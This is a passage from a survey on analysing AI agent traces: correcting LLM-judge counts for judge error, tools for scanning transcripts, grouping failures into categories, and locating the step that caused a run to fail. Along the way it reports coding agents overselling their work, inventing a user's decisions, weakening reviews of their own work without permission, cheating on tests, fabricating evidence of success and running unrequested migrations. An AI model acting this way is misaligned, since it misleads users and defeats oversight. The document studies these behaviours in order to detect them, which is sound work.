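Only 208 of the 500 flags, or about 42%, are real. False alarms outnumber correct flags because the judge reads far more clean runs than runs with the failure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that uncorrected counts are generally too high for rare failures and too low for common ones. For this judge, false alarms and missed cases cancel out at a prevalence of about 13%.

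The estimate of true prevalence depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the judge flags 5% of traces and its sensitivity is held fixed, the estimate is 5.1% at a specificity of 0.99 and zero at 0.95. A team that tests its judge on 100 clean traces and sees three false alarms can't rule out a specificity as low as 0.92 or as high as 0.99. For a rare failure, the team should therefore label many clean traces, even though the work is tedious and turns up hardly any failures.

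A shorter calculation, multiplying the number of flags by the precision and dividing by the recall, also gives 260. But precision depends on how common the failure is, so a figure measured on one agent doesn't carry over to another. If 20% of an agent's runs contained the failure, the same judge's flags would be right 87% of the time instead of 42%. Tang and colleagues can't finish this calculation because they have a precision but only a rating for recall.

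*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the full correction to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. Even if no pairs matched, it would flag about 3.2% of them, so the researchers set the corrected estimate to zero whenever it flagged a smaller share. They assumed that its error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs in the study. That assumption is risky for agent traces if most of the labelled traces are short and many of the others are long.

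The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it divides by a number close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers an alternative called PPI++, which starts with the failure rate that people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it by a weighted difference between how often the judge flags the full set and how often it flags the sample. PPI++ needs labelled traces from the agent under study, whereas a judge's sensitivity and specificity can in principle be reused for another agent if the judge's error rates are the same for both.

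### Tools for searching many traces

Few teams build all this from scratch. UK AISI and a company called Meridian Labs developed Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that runs "scanners" over thousands of traces in parallel. A scanner can be a simple word search or a prompt to a model. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners that look for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and calls to tools that aren't available. A call to an unavailable tool often points to a fault in the test setup, which the evaluators can fix by supplying the tool.

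AISI recommends reading traces by hand before running any scanner, then comparing the scanner's results with human labels. Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with traces such as runs that hit a limit and successes with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found a shortcut. They also suggest allowing a scanner to answer "other", with an explanation, so that it can record failures nobody anticipated. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to their paper and, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, has used similar tools to find agents cheating on CAISI's own tests.

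Docent, from the research lab Transluce, is more suited to exploration. *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* explains that Transluce built it because a single trace can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A user can ask in plain language why an agent fails on a benchmark and receive a report to check against the traces. Transluce's *Docent* lists a query language for counts, based on SQL, the standard language for databases. Docent can also group similar results and turn a loose description such as "cheating" into a detailed rubric for a judge.

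Open-ended search can find behaviour that nobody would have written a scanner for. In traces from InterCode, a set of coding and hacking tasks, Docent found a run in which GPT-4o, an older model, failed repeatedly and then produced nonsense about "chestnut facts". This is probably rare, but to measure how often it happens, someone would still have to define the behaviour, write a rubric and validate a judge.

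### Overselling in real coding sessions

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied these steps to two behaviours in about 8,600 sessions, drawn from SWE-chat and the lab's own use of coding agents. The first was overselling, where an agent's messages make its work look more complete or better tested than the trace supports. The second was monitor evasion, where an agent weakens a review or a check on its work without permission.

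Claude Fable drafted the rubrics from short descriptions and annotated examples, and the researchers revised them by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked some of the severe verdicts and made changes where needed. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict and used the disagreements to revise the rubrics again. The final judge was Claude Opus 5.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Severe | Transluce's own sessions | Severe |
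|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The 34.7% figure includes both mild and severe cases. In a mild case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. In a severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about product decisions, but its tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and committed them to the project as decisions. Under the rubric, a session counts even if the agent made only one misleading claim and later corrected it, so the figure is not the share of sessions that ended badly.

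Transluce compared its judge with a small set of human labels but doesn't report sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct these rates for the judge's errors. The severe rates are more sensitive to such errors, although they received more checking. If the judge wrongly called 1.8% of harmless sessions severe, false alarms could account for the entire severe overselling figure in SWE-chat. The sessions are also unevenly spread across users. One person's sessions contained 41 severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half of the total, possibly because that person's projects had explicit review rules that an agent could break.

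The 34.7% isn't comparable with the 22.58% that Tang and colleagues found for inaccurate reports. Their figure is a share of episodes, not sessions, and it leaves out false claims that no user challenged.

### Where model judges go wrong

Long traces are one difficulty. Transluce found omissions harder to catch than false statements, because the judge has to check the whole trace to establish that something never happened. For instance, an agent might say its code is ready to merge without having started the required review. Shortening the trace gives the judge less to read but may remove evidence. When Tang and colleagues reran 30 sessions at full length, 81.8% of the episodes found in either version appeared in both. They take this to mean that shortening rarely matters, but nearly one episode in five turned up in only one version. Some of that difference may come from the model's variation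 between attempts, which this comparison can't separate from the effect of shortening.

A judge can also detect a failure but have nowhere to record it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of conversations, reviewers confirmed nine recurring problems, of which the automated check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the check flagged none.

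The zero is weak evidence of how well the judge reads. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. By a keyword count, 114 of those notes concerned cart contents or order confirmation, but the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The automated check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

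Zhang and colleagues also argue that the judge mostly misses problems that span several turns, such as an agent losing track of which order the customer is confirming. The notes make this less certain, since most describe problems of this kind, although nobody verified that each note was right. Half of the 30 recurring problems that reviewers found, including all the safety problems, had no category in the rubric. The prevalence formula can't correct for this, because it has nothing to adjust when a check never flags anything.

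Adding a second model may not help if both models miss the same things. In the 500 sessions that both processed, GPT-5.4 found 340 episodes and Claude Opus 4.8 found 362, which suggests that the results aren't peculiar to one model. But both worked from the same logs and instructions. If the logs didn't show a file edit, the models' agreement about it is weak evidence. A better check uses evidence that the models didn't have, such as the final state of the database.

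Finally, a judge's output depends on its prompt. Tang and colleagues tried a shorter prompt for their second pass that kept the basic test but omitted the eight reasons for rejection. The share of records that passed rose from 56% to 74%, and 27 of the 30 additional records they read were false. At that rate, the shorter prompt would have lowered precision from 0.93 to about 0.73. In another trial, they asked for each label in a separate prompt instead of all at once, and the judge gave the same cause as before only 61% of the time. A team that rewords its judge's prompt should therefore measure the error rates again before comparing new counts with old ones, or it may mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the agent.

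## Grouping observations into failure types

A model that reads thousands of traces can write thousands of notes, too many to sort by hand the way the shop's developer sorted her five. Researchers automate the sorting in two main ways. One is to convert each note into numbers and group the notes whose numbers are similar. The other is to have a language model propose categories and revise them as it reads more notes.

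### Clustering notes by similarity

The first method uses an embedding model, which turns each note into a vector (a long list of numbers). Notes with similar meanings get similar vectors. A clustering algorithm then groups vectors that are close together. Finally, a language model reads a sample of notes from each group and writes a name and description for the group.

The choice of clustering algorithm affects which failures the catalogue can contain. K-means needs the number of clusters in advance and puts every note into one of them, however poor the fit. HDBSCAN finds dense regions, determines the number of clusters from the data and leaves isolated notes as outliers. The user sets a minimum cluster size. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which clusters agents' steps rather than notes about them, sets it to five. With that setting, a failure that appears in only four notes can't form a cluster,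 so anyone interested in rare failures has to read the outliers. *AgentCompass* (2025) moves an outlier into its most likely cluster if the probability is high enough. This leaves fewer outliers but could hide a new failure inside an existing category.

Some algorithms use a distance threshold instead. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.35 to group failure-mode titles, and warns that the result depends on the threshold and the embedding model. A loose threshold produces vague clusters, and a strict one splits a single failure across several clusters.

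Clusters can also form around the topic instead of the error. "Changed the price column without permission" and "Said the price bug was fixed but never ran the code" are both about prices, so they may end up in the same cluster although they describe different failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found this problem when it embedded only the prompts on which a model had failed, so it added the model's output and the checker's verdict to the text before embedding it. Raw steps are even harder to group by error. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, describes a system for analysing agents at the security company Rival, and notes that long blocks of code in a step can obscure the behaviour of interest. The method is attractive because it takes little compute. Taxi embeds each step once and can assign new steps to the nearest cluster without calling a language model.

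### Building categories batch by batch

In the second method, a language model reads a batch of notes, proposes categories, and combines them with those from earlier batches. *How Far Have LLMs Come Toward Automated SATD Taxonomy Construction?* (2025) applies this method to code comments in which programmers admit to taking shortcuts. The model gives each comment in a batch a name of one to three words. It merges the new names into the existing list, using a prompt that includes up to three examples of each older category. The main settings are the batch size, the number of examples carried forward, any limit on the number of categories, and the instructions on when to merge.

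Putting all the notes into one prompt would be simpler, but *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025), a study of robots, warns that this is impractical for large collections and that the results depend on the prompt's wording. Models also tend to produce vague categories. The prompt in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) forbids names such as "Other" and "General", but it lets the model ignore ambiguous cases, some of which may be failures that nobody has described yet.

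The order of the batches might matter too, because the first ones create the categories into which later notes are merged. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this with their system, AutoTraceGT, in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*. They ran three versions of a prompt on the same dataset, each with the traces in two different orders, and all six runs produced between 16 and 20 categories. When the order changed, the catalogues had an average similarity of 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.78 for catalogues from different datasets. The order therefore made little difference overall, but the measure compares the average of all categories and could miss the loss of one. The merging instructions had a clearer effect. When they stopped telling the model to prefer merging, a catalogue of coding failures grew from 20 categories to 26.

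### Which method gives better categories

Atla's *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025) favours clustering. Atla builds evaluation tools for agents, so this is a vendor's own test. Clustering scored 87.5% for how specific its categories were, against 54.7% for a model given many notes in a single prompt. The single prompt produced categories such as "inappropriate handoffs", while clustering separated handoffs to a nonexistent agent from failures to hand over to a support agent. But a model judge assigned the scores, and its recall was only 0.714 on a small set of human labels. A specific category can also still be wrong, and Atla didn't test building categories batch by batch.

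*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (Nakashima, Ishimoto et al., 2026) did, and its results suggest the opposite. It compared a batch method, TnT-LLM, and a clustering method, CLIMB, against eight taxonomies software researchers had made by hand. TnT-LLM's categories scored about as well as the human ones, though its taxonomies tended to be too complex. CLIMB's categories overlapped more, but it was 8 to 49 times cheaper. Language models did the scoring in this study too, and the material was source code and bug reports rather than agent traces.

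The two results may be compatible, because the inputs differed. Atla clustered notes that already stated what had gone wrong, whereas CLIMB clustered the raw material and did worst when choosing the right category required technical inference. If that explains the difference, clustering should work better after a person or a model has written down the error in each trace. Neither study tested this directly.

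### AutoTraceGT and the 73 to 91% figure

AutoTraceGT automates the kind of grounded theory work that people did by hand for MAST. A model reads each trace in pieces of 50 messages and attaches short codes with supporting quotations. After every 30 traces, it groups the codes into categories and compares these with the existing codebook, and can then add, merge, split or flag categories. The process stops when additions make up less than 20% of these decisions in two consecutive rounds. This is a loose version of saturation, since new categories may still be appearing. Finally, the model writes an account of why runs fail.

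Lu and colleagues compared the resulting categories with failure modes that experts had identified on three benchmarks. They used GPT-5 to judge whether two descriptions referred to the same failure, based mainly on whether a fix for one would also fix the other.

| | ALFWorld (household tasks) | GAIA (research questions) | WebShop (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed traces | 100 | 50 | 50 |
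| Human failure modes that AutoTraceGT covered | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| AutoTraceGT categories with a human counterpart | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Traces whose human explanation a category covered | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| Human failure modes that a single prompt covered | 60.0% | 54.5% | 63.6% |

The main result, in the second row, is that AutoTraceGT recovers 73 to 91% of human failure modes. This shows that a model can describe most of the kinds of failure that experts described, but not that it would find those failures in the right traces or count them correctly. On GAIA, the categories covered the experts' explanation in only 58% of traces. Failures that both the experts and the model missed don't affect the score. The percentages are approximate at best, because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the 15, 11 and 10 human failure modes that Lu and colleagues list.

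Working in batches seems to help, since AutoTraceGT covered more than the single prompt on every benchmark. But AutoTraceGT also produced 13 to 20 categories, while the single prompt produced 10 to 12, and some of its advantage may come from having more chances to match.

Two annotators checked the judge on 100 pairs of descriptions. When they agreed with each other but not with the judge, it had usually rejected a match that they both saw, so the judge was, if anything, too strict. They also reviewed the 17 categories without a human counterpart. They considered all of them real behaviours and both classed 14 as failures, such as announcing a change of plan and then carrying on as before. The experts' list was therefore incomplete, and a category that lowers AutoTraceGT's score may be a real failure that the experts missed.

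### From a catalogue to rates in Gym-Anything

A catalogue doesn't show how often each type of failure occurs until someone applies it to every trace. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) did this for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. All 2,981 traces came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 2,280 of the runs had failed.

First, a language model summarised each trace without access to the run's pass or fail result. The researchers then shuffled the summaries into batches that mixed different programs, and had a model list recurring patterns. Its instructions prohibited naming programs, buttons or menus, which helps keep the patterns from being grouped by topic. Merging duplicates left 15 patterns. A model then compared every summary with all 15.

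| Pattern | Measure | Failed runs | Passed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries actions that had no effect | Average share of steps | 78% | 39% |
| Meets an access problem, such as a failed login | Average share of steps | 23% | 4% |
| Switches from the program's interface to another tool, such as the command line | Share of runs | 38% | 19% |
| Checks its work after a change | Share of runs | 70% | 91% |
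| Saves or exports the result | Share of runs | 33% | 52% |

Since the model matched patterns to summaries rather than full traces, these rates miss any behaviour that a summary omitted.

Tool switching was twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones, but it's a weak warning sign because most runs without it also failed. The percentages imply that about 87% of runs with tool switching failed, compared with about 71% of those without it.

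### Common in failed runs is not the same as a cause

An agent may switch tools because a login has failed or the program has frozen, and the same obstacle may then cause the run to fail, so these figures are not enough to conclude that agents should stop switching. The figures for saving are similarly hard to interpret, because saving usually comes at the end of a task and agents that get that far are more likely to pass.

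Task difficulty can reverse an apparent effect. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 traces from 19 coding agents that had attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But they also compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. In this comparison, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones, and were longer on 63% of the tasks.

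The reversal can happen because hard tasks take more steps and also fail more often. Suppose the shop's agent does 200 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

| Tasks | Short runs that fail | Long runs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Hard | 16 of 20 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All | 32 of 100 (32%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

Overall, long runs fail nearly twice as often as short ones, even though they fail less often on both easy and hard tasks. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs here because most of the long runs are on hard tasks. A developer who saw only the last row might limit the agent to short runs, which would cut off 42 long runs that were going to succeed.

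Comparing runs on the same task doesn't settle the matter either, because in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data the successful and failed runs on a task come from different agents, and the better agents may work for longer. They also found that agents that wait longer before their first edit solve more tasks, but this too may reflect other differences between the agents. Claude Opus 4.5 typically read for about nine steps before editing, while the much older Claude 3 Opus edited at once. The two models differ in many other ways, so forcing the older one to wait might not help it.

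Repeated runs by one agent on one task would remove both problems, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run for each pairing. Even then, an early mistake could make a run longer. The most direct test is to change the behaviour, for example by blocking the command line, and rerun the same tasks.

### What makes a category useful

A category is most useful for repair when one remedy would fix most of its cases. The shop developer's category of unwanted changes may be too broad for that. Blocking migrations would have protected the price column but wouldn't have stopped the agent from renaming functions. If she made the agent ask before any change outside the request, that might prevent both problems, and she could keep them in one category. The right grouping depends partly on which remedies are available.

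A category also needs a clear boundary. For *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work, people reviewed the clusters and specified what each category includes and excludes. *ProbeAgent* (2026) accepts a description only if it covers every failure in its group and none of the nearest failures outside it.

Annotators should apply the category consistently. When Atla had experts annotate about 50 failed customer-service traces, they agreed closely on which steps were wrong (0.865 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa) but hardly agreed on which error type to choose from a fixed list (0.094). Their free-form notes were often similar even when their labels differed, so the disagreement probably came more from the list than from the annotators, though Atla has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

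Finally, categories should stay the same when the model changes, or nobody can tell whether an update fixed a failure. Clustering new traces from scratch can find new failures but loses the link with the old categories. Atla therefore matches old and new clusters by the traces they share. In one example, after the number of traces had grown by about 30%, one cluster had absorbed another and a new one had appeared. Keeping the old categories is also risky. Dar warns that an outdated taxonomy can distort the view of new behaviour.

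### A general catalogue or one for each product

Gym-Anything's failure patterns apply to 200 programs because they avoid terms specific to any one program. Researchers could therefore use a general catalogue like this to compare an agent's behavior in a spreadsheet and a medical imaging tool. A team that adopts one also learns about failures that others have already found.

However, general categories rarely show a developer what to repair. The label "access problem", for example, doesn't identify which login failed. Lu and colleagues similarly criticise the experts' label "inefficient plan" on WebShop because it combined several behaviours that need different remedies. General lists can also take a lot of work to maintain. Atla spent several weeks adapting its taxonomy as it moved from customer service to data analysis and then to general research tasks, because each new kind of error meant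 splitting or merging old categories.

A team repairing one product has a stronger case for making its own catalogue, because the categories can follow the product's parts and the available fixes. Researchers who compare many agents need common definitions and must accept some loss of detail. A team can also use both kinds of category by assigning each of its own to a broader type. The shop could record "runs a migration without permission" under "breaks an explicit instruction", using the first to decide what to block and the second to compare its agent with others.

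## Locating the step that ruined a run, and the public datasets for it

A developer can use a category to predict what kind of failure to expect, but not to find where it happened in a trace of a hundred steps. Researchers call this search failure attribution. They usually look for the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave this idea a formal definition that later work has adopted. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results when someone replaces a mistaken action at step t with a correct one. The decisive step t* is then:

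t* = the smallest t for which Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

Suppose the shop's developer counts a run as failed if it breaks her instruction. The steps before her agent's migration contain no mistake. If the agent had corrected the query instead, the run would have succeeded, so the migration is the decisive step.

The definition depends on what happens after the correction. The later steps can't stay as recorded, because they respond to a result that no longer exists. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the system continue from the corrected step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues instead assume that the actions after step t become correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake decisive, however harmless, because correcting it also removes every later mistake. They can't mean that, since they also say that some mistakes don't lead to failure.

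*AgentRx* instead targets the "first unrecoverable failure", the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent doesn't recover. A reader can look for it without rerunning anything, because the trace shows whether the agent recovered, though not whether it could have.

### Hard cases for the definition

One step clearly caused the shop's run to fail, but many failed runs have no single obvious cause. Suppose the agent runs the migration and later edits the payments folder, which the developer has put off limits. Correcting only the second step leaves the first violation in place. If the first step is corrected and the agent still edits the folder when it continues, no single correction makes the run succeed, so the run has no decisive step.

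If the agent breaks the query, repairs it and then runs the migration, correcting the first error would probably change nothing, because the agent would still run the migration. *AgentRx* reports a similar case in which a published label points to an error that the system recovered from. The label marks the step where the lead agent handed the work from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one, but the run was lost only later, when the system relied on a file that it had made up.

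A model can also act differently on each replay, so one success after a correction may be luck. A fair test would replay the run several times from step t, with and without the correction, and compare the success rates. The search in *AgenTracer* corrects one step at a time from the start, replays the run once after each correction, and stops at the first success. If 20 steps come before the decisive one, and a replay from each of them has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, the search will stop too early 64% of the time.

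Some runs fail because the task can't be done. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), an agent failed 100 runs on a tool-use benchmark, and the researchers set 12 aside because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure.

The definitions treat these cases differently:

| Case | Correct one step, let the agent continue | Correct one step, assume no later mistakes | First unrecoverable failure |
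|---|---|---|---|
| Two errors, each enough to fail the run | None, if the agent repeats the second error | The first error | The first error |
| An error that the agent repairs, then a fatal one | The fatal error | The repaired error | The fatal error |
| A run that turns out differently on each replay | Depends on the replay | The first error | The first error left unrepaired in the recorded run |
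| A task that nobody could complete | None | None | The step where the agent met the obstacle |

Most datasets nevertheless record one step per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that real failures often have several defensible explanations, and that earlier studies underrated language models by accepting only one. This is plausible for runs with two errors that were each enough to cause the failure, but less convincing for a run like the shop's, where a developer would learn little from a second explanation. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, have several acceptable answers.

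### Asking a model to find the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When dataset to test whether models can find decisive steps. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that mostly require research on the web or in files. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and each contributed one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system with five hand-designed agents.

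Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. They had to check, for instance, whether a website lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three settled these by discussion.

The researchers then tried three ways of getting the same labels from a model. In the all-at-once method, the model is given the whole trace and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, the trace is revealed one step at a time, and the model stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In binary search, the model is asked which half of the trace contains the mistake, then is given only that half and asked again, until one step remains. A 64-step trace therefore takes six questions.

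With GPT-4o as the judge, and the correct answer to the question supplied, the results were:

| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

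The paper's headline figures are 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. They come from different methods, and each is an average across the two kinds of system, with and without the correct answer. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

In step-by-step reading, the model judges each step without the later ones, so it may flag a mistake that the agent goes on to repair, and one false alarm ends the search. In binary search, one wrong choice discards the half that contains the answer. The all-at-once method did worse than chance at naming the exact step in the generated systems. On the Magentic-One runs, however, it landed within five steps of the label 43% of the time, compared with 34% for step-by-step reading. A developer who plans to read the surrounding steps might prefer it, especially since it used about a fifth as many tokens.

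### Checking steps against constraints

*AgentRx* gives the judge more evidence. It has a model write constraints that a correct run should satisfy. Some come from the tool descriptions and, if there is one, the policy the agent must follow. Others come from the task and what has happened in the run so far. Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion to test. Code checks assertions about structured data, such as whether two numbers are equal, and a model checks the rest.

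In one customer-service run, the agent looked up a product and reported 11 available T-shirt options. A constraint recounted the options in the tool's response and found the number was wrong. For the shop, a constraint might require that any database command the agent runs not change the schema, and the migration would violate it.

AgentRx collects the violations in a log, with the evidence for each. A judge then reads the log and the trace and picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure, though it may overrule the log. The researchers compared this with a plain judge that didn't see the log, using GPT-5 for both:

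| Runs | Median steps | Plain judge finds the step | Best AgentRx setting finds the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Incidents in cloud services | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from older datasets | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

*AgentRx* reports an average relative improvement of 75% over the Who&When method in locating the step. Its gain over the plain judge averages about 7 percentage points, and even that is overstated because the last column takes the best of several settings for each group. On the cloud incidents, the best setting used only a checklist of failure types, without the violations. A simpler explanation for the high accuracy there is that half of those runs had three steps or fewer.

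The violations can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the lead agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not. The log flagged step 51, where a safety filter blocked a request, and the judge wrongly identified the filter as the cause of the failure. The constraint checks also raise the cost of a diagnosis from $0.05 to $0.18 per run in the cheaper of the two versions. The increase is small for someone debugging ten runs, but it adds up for a company checking thousands a day.

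### Replaying runs and planting faults

AgenTracer looks for the decisive step by changing the run and observing the outcome. An analyser model receives the failed trace, any error messages and the correct solution. For each step, it proposes a small correction that shouldn't reveal the whole solution, and the system continues from there. AgenTracer treats the first step whose correction leads to success as the decisive one.

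Correcting a step and replaying the run from there comes closest to the formal definition, but a long trace may need dozens of replays. It also requires an environment that can return to its state at any step, which rules out runs that sent real emails or changed live websites. And if a correction reveals too much of the solution, the run can succeed even though the original step was not at fault.

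AgenTracer therefore also starts from successful runs, corrupting one step and letting the system continue. If the run then fails, the corrupted step is the decisive one by construction, so no human has to label it. Using both techniques, Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent systems and trained a small model on them. They report that it beat much larger models on Who&When, and that its feedback improved the performance of other multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. The second result is more useful because it doesn't depend on matching anyone's label.

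Who&When Pro applies fault planting on a much larger scale. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs, 6,257 of them text-only and the rest including images or video. Its makers planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. The labels give the responsible agent, the step and the type of error.

### The best results in late 2026

The best published scores on Who&When have risen a good deal, although they are hard to compare. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports finding the exact step in 47.6% of the runs by generated systems and 34.5% of the Magentic-One runs, without showing the judge the correct answer. Those were the highest scores among the methods it compared.

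Their method, SOAP, uses the internal representations that an open model forms while reading a trace. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so SOAP learns from a collection of failed runs what ordinary steps look like and gives high error scores to steps that fit the pattern poorly. The highest score often goes to a later symptom of the mistake. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent many later steps trying to recover. SOAP therefore measures how strongly each later step draws on earlier ones and passes some of the later step's error score back to them.

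The test sets were small. The Magentic-One set had 29 runs, half of the 58 available, so each run changes the result by more than three percentage points. The comparison also used GPT-4o and open models with eight or nine billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do better.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.9% accuracy on Who&When Pro. Its method learns from labelled runs which words and fragments of words distinguish a faulty step from the others in the same trace. It then scores each step separately and picks the one with the highest score. But when the researchers trained and tested it on TraceElephant, a dataset of 218 naturally occurring failures, it found the exact step in only 27.1% of runs.

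The two datasets differ in more than planting. Who&When Pro gave RecordRoute far more labelled runs to learn from, and its runs are much shorter, at about 6 steps compared with 27. The amount of training can't fully explain the drop, because the score of an open model trained on neither dataset also fell, from 62% to 24%. Run length could account for much of that.

RecordRoute may be more useful for producing a shortlist of steps than for picking a single one. On 126 Who&When runs averaging about nine steps, its top-ranked step was the labelled one 37% of the time, while its top three included the labelled step 78% of the time.

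### How planted faults give themselves away

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether planted faults are too easy to find. Recognising a mistaken step should usually require comparing it with other steps. In one run, an agent in a household game announces that a book is ready to be placed, and only an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book.

They trained a simple classifier that uses the words of one step at a time and can't make such comparisons. It found the planted step in all 311 runs of one system in Who&When Pro, while GPT-4.1, given the whole trace, found it in only 59% of them. The classifier also found the planted step in 95% of the 3,276 runs of another system. Together, the two systems supply more than half of the dataset's text runs.

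In the smaller system, the planting process had left another clue, because the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao fine-tuned small language models on these runs, and the models scored nearly 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, these scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. The fine-tuned models had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, so they would be unreliable for developers who used them on other agents.

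Xu and Gao also examined AFTraj, a dataset with both planted and natural failures. On its test set, GPT-4.1 and a one-step classifier tied at 50.3%, but they succeeded on different runs:

| Method | Planted failures (108) | Natural failures (55) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1, reading every step so far | 48.1% | 54.5% |

Part of this contrast may come from the tasks, because every coding failure in the test set was planted and most of the natural failures came from tool-use tasks. But in a separate experiment limited to tool-use tasks, the words of a step were still more useful than its position and format for locating planted failures, but not natural ones. The ranking of two methods on such a dataset can therefore depend on how many faults its makers planted, and a high score on planted faults alone is weak evidence that a method can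 debug a real run.

### Failures that start early and stay hidden

Natural failures also show how long an agent continues after its decisive mistake. *Failure as a Process* examined 1,794 runs by coding agents, of which 1,184 failed. The runs cover 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and every combination of seven models and three harnesses.

For each failed run, annotators marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered (lock-in), and the first visible sign of trouble. In one run, the agent tried to enter the project folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it was committed to building a website in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the work to the project's history.

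The median failed run had 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, half had locked in by about step 12, and half had shown a visible sign by about step 16. In 39% of the failed runs, the decisive error and the lock-in fell on the same step, which left no time for a repair. The annotators judged that 239 runs could still have been saved more than ten steps after the error.

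Most decisive errors came from misusing information the agent already had or could have checked. The most common, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. One agent saw a message that the program `sudo`, which grants administrator rights, was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder, so it created the folder elsewhere.

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Another 24% kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all the steps taken after lock-in. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after lock-in.

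Such failures are hard to catch while they happen. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already locked in. It caught 18.2% of the cases when it knew only the name of the task, and 28.8% when it knew the task's main requirements. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it raised an alarm before lock-in for fewer than one failure in ten.

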